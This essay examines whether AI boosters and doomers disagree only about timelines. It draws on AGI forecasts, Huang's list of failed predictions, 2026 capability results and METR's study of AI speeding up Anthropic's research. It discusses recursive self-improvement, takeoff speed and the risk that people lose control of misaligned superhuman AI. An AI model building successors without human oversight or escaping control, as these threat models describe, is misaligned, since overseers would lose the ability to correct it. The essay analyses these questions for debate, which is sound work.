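Suppose a booster and a doomer both learn for certain that a company will switch on a superintelligence on 1 January 2030. If the two sides differ only on timing, they have nothing left to argue about, so any remaining dispute must have another cause.

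Applying the test to the three imaginary people in the worked example means setting the chance of capability to 1 for each of them. The doomer's estimate of the risk then rises from 30 to 38 per cent and the booster's from 0.04 to 0.05 per cent, so they are still about 750 times apart. The capability sceptic's estimate rises from 1.9 to 38 per cent, the same as the doomer's. The hypothesis can therefore be true of a sceptic without being true of a booster.

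An early arrival of superintelligence could also change a real person's beliefs about how it would be built and how fast. Suppose someone expected it in 2080, after several new inventions. If it came much sooner, he would learn that something close to present methods had been enough and that the last stretch of development had taken about three years. If he then became alarmed, the speed or the method might have alarmed him more than the early date.

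### People who expect it soon

Liron Shapira, the podcaster who interviewed Byrnes, has debated Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who also makes videos about the future of AI. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, Shapira says they both believe "godlike AI is coming". Israetel expects it to bring a utopia, while Shapira fears it will kill everyone. They would still disagree about that even if they agreed on the year it will arrive.

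Better-known people are no easier to sort into boosters and doomers by their timelines. In April 2026 Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Yet in the October interview he warned against legislating before people understand the technology, because he thinks wrong regulation is worse than none.

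The *AI 2027* team expects something similar at least as soon, and wants the whole industry to pause. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose to have only AI researchers over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR assessment suggesting that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

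The history of their forecasts is a rough test of whether the two sides differ only on timing. When they published the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything was 2028. By November 2025 he had moved it to 2030. Then his dates began to move earlier again, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Throughout, he and his colleagues thought that nobody knew how to control such a system. Moving the date later had not reassured them, though moving it earlier made them more urgent because it left less time to find out how.

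Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories. In a December 2025 interview, he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis's definition is closer to Legg's full AGI, so Legg and Hassabis may be further apart than their dates suggest.

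The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Its median forecast in June was 2050, Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
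| Legg | December 2025 | Mental tasks most people do | 50% by 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | June 2026 | Beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 |

The milestones differ too much to rank the forecasts, but the panel's median is clearly the furthest from the rest. Hassabis, who promises a century of change in a decade, has a timeline close to those of people who want to stop the work, and all of their dates are decades earlier than the panel's. A person's timeline therefore shows whether they take AGI within a few years seriously, but it is a poor guide to whether they are a booster or a doomer.

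### People who expect it late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), where Yudkowsky works, is much more certain about the outcome of advanced AI than about its timing. In *The Problem*, MIRI staff (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Like Yudkowsky and Soares in their book, they expect current methods to end in extinction whenever such AI arrives. A delay would help only if researchers used it to find better methods.

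Some people doubt that any realistic delay would give researchers enough time to solve alignment. One LessWrong reader, commenting on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, was pessimistic about solving the technical problems even with 100 years of work, and thought success possible but not probable. LeCun also expects superhuman machines eventually, but he trusts engineers to build in guardrails, so the two would still disagree if both expected those machines in 2100.

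When Ng compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, his only argument was that the problem is far off. Russell answered this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* by imagining that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, when nobody would think it too soon to worry. A distant problem can wait only if preparing for it takes less time than is left, and Ng and the LessWrong reader would disagree sharply about whether it does.

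Some sceptics, though, would lose most of their reassurance if the date changed. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered the Anthropic employees' warnings in September 2026 with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which first argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. That is a reason to doubt that those companies will build the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine would be safe. Someone who relied on this point alone would need a new argument if the machine arrived on 1 January 2030. But Newport is not a booster, so his view doesn't support the claim that boosters and doomers differ only on timing.

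### A late change can be a fast one

The date when AI reaches a given level is separate from the speed at which it improves afterward. Computer chess and Go show that an earlier date does not always mean faster progress. A program called Mac Hack played in human chess tournaments at an amateur level in 1967, but it took another thirty years for Deep Blue to beat the world champion. Computers mastered Go later but much faster. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within about a year they went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

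People who disagree about AI differ on whether AGI arrives early or late and on whether change then comes fast or slowly, and all four combinations have supporters. Kokotajlo expects early AGI and fast change, Ruthenis expects late AGI and fast change, and LeCun expects late AGI and slow change. Andreessen thinks AGI is already here and will change society slowly.

Forecasters who model this have to estimate the two quantities separately. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the first stage ends when AI can take over all the coding at a leading company. The second runs from there to AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. They had recently allowed for the time it takes to train a new model with each improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set a six-month minimum for the second stage in a quarter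 of his simulated futures, to allow for delays nobody had thought of. Their dates for automated coding hardly changed.

How fast AI advances affects whether people can control it, because slow progress gives them time to find and correct failures. Suppose it takes a year to notice what is wrong with the most advanced AI, understand it and build the next system differently, and that each year has a 30 per cent chance of producing a dependable method of control. The chance of reaching superintelligence without such a method is then about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) if the move from human-level AI takes ten years, and 70 per cent if it takes one.

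Two people could agree on every figure in that calculation except the length of the takeoff. If asked whether humanity will lose control of AI, one would sound like a booster and the other like a doomer. A survey would record a deep disagreement about control, even though they agree on how hard AI is to control.

The LessWrong reader disagrees with boosters in a different way. If success has a less than 50 per cent chance even after 100 years, and the chance is the same every year, the yearly chance is below 0.7 per cent. A ten-year takeoff would then have a less than 7 per cent chance of producing a solution. Slowing down makes sense to people who think they can learn from each failure, but it does little for those who think the lessons won't carry over to a much more capable AI.

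### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan's views on how fast AI will change society and whether people can control it are closely linked. The Limitless Podcast, introducing his debate with Kokotajlo, summarised his position as AI being "ultimately controllable and slow to reshape society". Commenting on a chart of how much of its own research Anthropic has automated, Narayanan predicted that people would keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task. He expects this to slow progress, and he is glad of it because people can check what is happening wherever they are still needed. He thinks this could change under "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He would rather governments regulated that process than limited computing power.

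So if companies closed the loop, Narayanan would lose his reason for expecting slow change and much of his reason for expecting control. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the two scenarios in the same way. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on people using the previous one in the real world.

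In November 2025 they and Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* published their points of agreement in Asterisk, as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together after a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides expected AI to keep behaving like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, things would not be normal at all.

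Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived by 2035, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. This is the closest that sceptics of this kind have come in public to testing their views on the same timeline as the other side, and much of their reassurance did not hold up. The date itself mattered less than what it would show about how AI develops. They think nobody can build strong AGI just by making models larger in a lab, and that the need for experience in the world limits the pace. Strong AGI by 2035 would be evidence that this limit never existed.

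The two sides still disagreed in part about control. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not run critical systems on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in safeguards other than alignment. *AI 2027* accepted this for weaker systems but expected those safeguards to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

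Narayanan has kept to this conditional position. In July 2026 he told a machine learning conference that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). By November he and two co-authors were charting views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). The three put many AI chief executives high on the first axis and low on the second, and themselves high on both. A booster and a doomer who both expect AI to easily overcome those obstacles would be in the same corner of the chart.

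### Williams on direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams describes the belief in that corner in more detail. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published on 22 November, calls it the "superintelligence perspective" and divides it into three claims:

1. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
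2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people at virtually every mental task.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

He observes that each claim combines a direction, a speed and a scale. He thinks the direction is right, partly because superforecasters in 2022 gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July of that year. But he doubts the speed and the scale, partly because extraordinary things seldom happen, and under this perspective the largest and fastest transformation in history would happen within a few years.

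That reason is much stronger against the next three years than against the next hundred, so it is largely an argument about timing. Other sceptics also dispute the speed of change. Sacks argues against a rapid takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, questions how fast recursive self-improvement would be. Williams grants that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. At most, he says, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual than believers expect. But the claim that superintelligence will be less powerful is not only about timing, because if AI levels off somewhat above human ability, waiting longer won't produce the machine that Yudkowsky fears.

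Williams's three claims are not about danger, so Amodei and Yudkowsky could both accept them with few changes and still disagree about control. When Williams says believers are wrong about speed, he is disagreeing with both boosters and doomers who expect rapid progress, but he does not settle their disagreement with each other.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Five days later Dwarkesh Patel released *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel says they agreed on much more than he expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil's median estimate for full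 automation is 2040.

He traces the gap to one mechanism, the "software-only singularity". Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Better AI finds ways to get more out of both, which improves the AI further, and the loop runs for a long time before it fizzles out, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to consider this likely. So even their disagreement about dates comes from a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

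The difference in timing is rather small. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60 per cent and the two agreed about everything else, their estimates of the danger before 2029 would differ by a factor of three. Both think the situation is extreme enough that the world needs a plan, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

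Apart from timing, Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them. Today's models are mostly pleasant to deal with, but the two differed over how much people can infer from that about future models.

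## Whether the shared beliefs are inflated

Kokotajlo, Erdil, Amodei and Yudkowsky all expect AI to do nearly all human work eventually, though Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when. The fourth premise of the shared-error thesis is that such beliefs are exaggerated.

A claim about today's AI is inflated if the systems fall short of it in tests, and a dated forecast is inflated if the date passes without the event happening. Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 yet, but people can ask whether the evidence justifies the forecaster's confidence. A fair record also has to include forecasts that turned out too low.

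### Huang's list of failed predictions

At the All-In Summit on 15 September 2026, Huang listed six predictions about AI and said all had proved wrong. He wanted somebody held accountable for them, according to 龙. A week later he told Klein that the doomers' "track record is horrible", as Scribner reports. He didn't say who had made the predictions. The table gives the closest well-known statement to each prediction.

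| Huang's version | Closest statement | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces radiologists within five years | Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | 2021–2026 | Wrong about the job, and too early about the scans |
| AI writes 90% of code in 6–12 months | Amodei, March 2025: 3–6 months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Half of entry-level jobs vanish in 6–9 months | Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | 2026–2030 | Still open |
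| Half of white-collar jobs vanish next year | Jim Farley, head of Ford, 2025: half of US white-collar workers | No date | Nobody can score it |
| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | OpenAI, 2019: withheld the full model at first | – | OpenAI released it nine months later |
| Llama 3 is too dangerous to release | No obvious source | – | Meta released it in 2024 |

Hinton was wrong when he told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals still need them. Huang says AI now reads scans throughout the field, so the forecast failed largely because reading scans is only part of the job. Huang made the same distinction between a job's tasks and its purpose at an Adobe conference in 2026, according to TechRadar's *'You have to separate the task from the purpose of the job'*. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis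 and had got the timing wrong. When he made the forecast, he was working at Google and wasn't yet warning the public about AI, so overestimating a technology he had helped to invent was more like a booster's mistake than a doomer's.

The deadline for the prediction about entry-level jobs has not passed. Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. If Huang was referring to this statement when he said the deadline had passed, he misstated the deadline as less than a year.

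Amodei missed his deadline for code, but his forecast has since come close to being true at his own company. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote much of it. If that engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude would be writing seven of every eight lines, or 88 per cent. The company says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

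OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was overdone, but it was not about extinction. Governments now take such worries more seriously. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company closed public access to them over security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Huang said then that the government was right to focus on national security.

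Four of the six predictions are about jobs and code, where some forecasters have expected too much too soon. None is about superintelligence or extinction. Sina's *黄仁勋：90%代码由AI生成并没有发生* (2026) praises Huang for wanting forecasters to answer for their predictions, but points out that failed countdowns can't prove that a future danger won't arrive.

Huang could have cited more relevant failures. In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, was then eager to build such a machine. In April 2024 Musk, who both sells AI and fears it, said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. In these cases the hope and the fear did rest on the same inflated forecast, as the shared-error thesis says.

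### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other threats in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

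The forecasters also underestimated AI on three other tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long passages. Superforecasters had put the probability of the scores AI achieved at 7 to 20 per cent, and experts at 21 to 44 per cent. Four underestimates look more like bias than bad luck, though they aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because progress in language models helped to cause all of them.

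The same people expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

Even Yudkowsky didn't expect the Olympiad result so soon. He and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, compared their forecasts of it in the winter of 2021–22. Yudkowsky, the doomer, gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of gold by 2025, the highest of the four forecasts. Christiano gave it about 8 per cent.

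Kokotajlo did better with a scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams, a sceptic about superintelligence, says it has held up surprisingly well. For example, Kokotajlo foresaw training runs costing $100 million and American export controls on AI chips. But people remember this scenario because it was good, and it would be unfair to judge all doomers by their most successful forecaster or by Huang's list.

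Forecasters have tended to overestimate AI's effect on jobs and underestimate its performance on tests. A test result depends mostly on the AI system, whereas the number of radiologists a hospital employs also depends on its patients, its insurers and the law. Someone can therefore be right about AI's abilities and badly wrong about how quickly they will change the economy, which is the mistake Andreessen attributes to both utopians and doomers.

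### What AI can do in late 2026

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced. Williams thinks this may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2025 some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts doubted that AI would solve any of them by 2040.

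AI is much less reliable at ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high, though the model still fell short on nearly three projects in five.

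Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

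These results can be reconciled because formal proofs are easier to check than research reports. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that passes. But no program can reliably check whether a report has picked out the finding that matters, and a model that rates its own output above better work is bad at recognizing when to try again.

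The results do show that some boosters exaggerate what AI can do now. In early September 2026, Huang declared on X that AGI had arrived, in response to news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*). His examples at the summit ten days later were narrow, but GPT-6 Astra is a general model. In Anthropic's comparison, the model succeeded on about 21 per cent of the freelance projects. By the usual definition of AGI, Huang's claim was inflated, and so was Andreessen's.

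Most doomers don't make this mistake, because they fear a machine that nobody has built. Only boosters, then, make the clearest exaggeration about present AI, which counts against the thesis that the two camps share an error. AI systems have also proved theorems, which counts against the critics' view that AI is mostly hype.

AI is also improving quickly enough for such verdicts to go out of date within months. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Williams reports that this length has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, it grows eightfold to sixteenfold in a year. But a system that fails half the time needs supervision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research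 are also getting harder to measure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most doomers and some boosters, including Amodei, expect AI to speed up its own development. In September 2026 the critic Jones said there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. Since then, outside researchers have published a detailed study of what is happening inside a leading lab.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index combining many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval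 of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, and without AI it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

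Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

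Anthropic claimed less progress in public than in private, although critics might suspect it of exaggerating to impress investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly two, so the company may have had a reason to prefer a lower number.

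The result also surprised people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If doomers systematically inflated their forecasts of self-improvement, these forecasts should have been too high.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much help researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If each used to contribute half, doubling the total from 1 to 2 would require the contribution from algorithms to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, three times its old rate. Cotra uses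 a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays fixed. Doubling or tripling that progress then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The similarity of the two figures is weak evidence for either, because Cotra's estimate depends on very simple assumptions and METR's 2025 trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge their own speed.

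Cotra's most alarming claim is that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a "naive extrapolation" in which the acceleration compounds. The main uncertainty is whether it will compound. If the pace doubles once and stays there, three years would bring six years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every year, three years would bring fourteen years of progress (2 + 4 + 8), and the fifth year alone would bring 32 years' worth. Anthropic has had about one year at the doubled pace, and the first year is the same in both cases.

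In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development, which is plausible given these results. If a project needed five of the two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, an agent working alone would complete it about 2 per cent of the time.

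Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. DeepMind may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may use the phrase to mean something milder, as Huang does.

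Jones's claim is therefore too strong if self-improvement means AI helping people to build better AI faster, because METR found good evidence of that at Anthropic, even with the redactions. If it means a loop that runs without people, Jones is right that nobody has shown one. Acharya calls a lab "autocatalytic" when it uses its own technology to improve its processes, and that description fits the evidence from Anthropic quite well. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the process will level off, as he expects, or accelerate out of control, as many doomers fear.

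Premise 4 therefore has mixed support. Some boosters exaggerate what AI can already do, and people in both camps have sometimes expected superintelligence or job losses much too early. But the belief that AI will soon do most mental work better than people looks less exaggerated than it did when Bender called it hype in 2025. Nobody has yet tested the belief in superintelligence, so critics can reasonably call those who hold it too confident, but can't cite a measurement that proves them wrong.

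### Why a good record on capability doesn't settle control

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could think that Anthropic had underestimated how much its models contributed to research without concluding that they were about to cause a disaster.

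The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is likewise very little evidence about whether boosters or doomers are right. Suppose that before the proof, the imaginary booster and doomer both gave AI an 80 per cent chance of finding one by 2030, and the capability sceptic gave it 5 per cent. The proof is strong evidence against the sceptic's view, because it was sixteen times as likely on the other two views. But the booster and the doomer thought it equally likely, so it doesn't change an observer's odds between them.

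Waiting may not settle the matter soon either. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* that Huang sees zero chance of AI ending the world by 2030. That is also a forecast, and its deadline is several years away. Suppose a doomer gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance over the same period. If nothing terrible happens, Huang will have been right, but the doomer will have thought this outcome 90 per cent likely, so it would favour Huang by only ten to nine. It would count for even less against someone who expects the danger to begin with a system that nobody has built by then.

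The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have come due and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimates of that risk to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and superforecasters didn't change each other's views much, even though they had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments.

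More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. If he does, both groups will have underestimated AI again, but people will still need separate evidence about whether they can control it.
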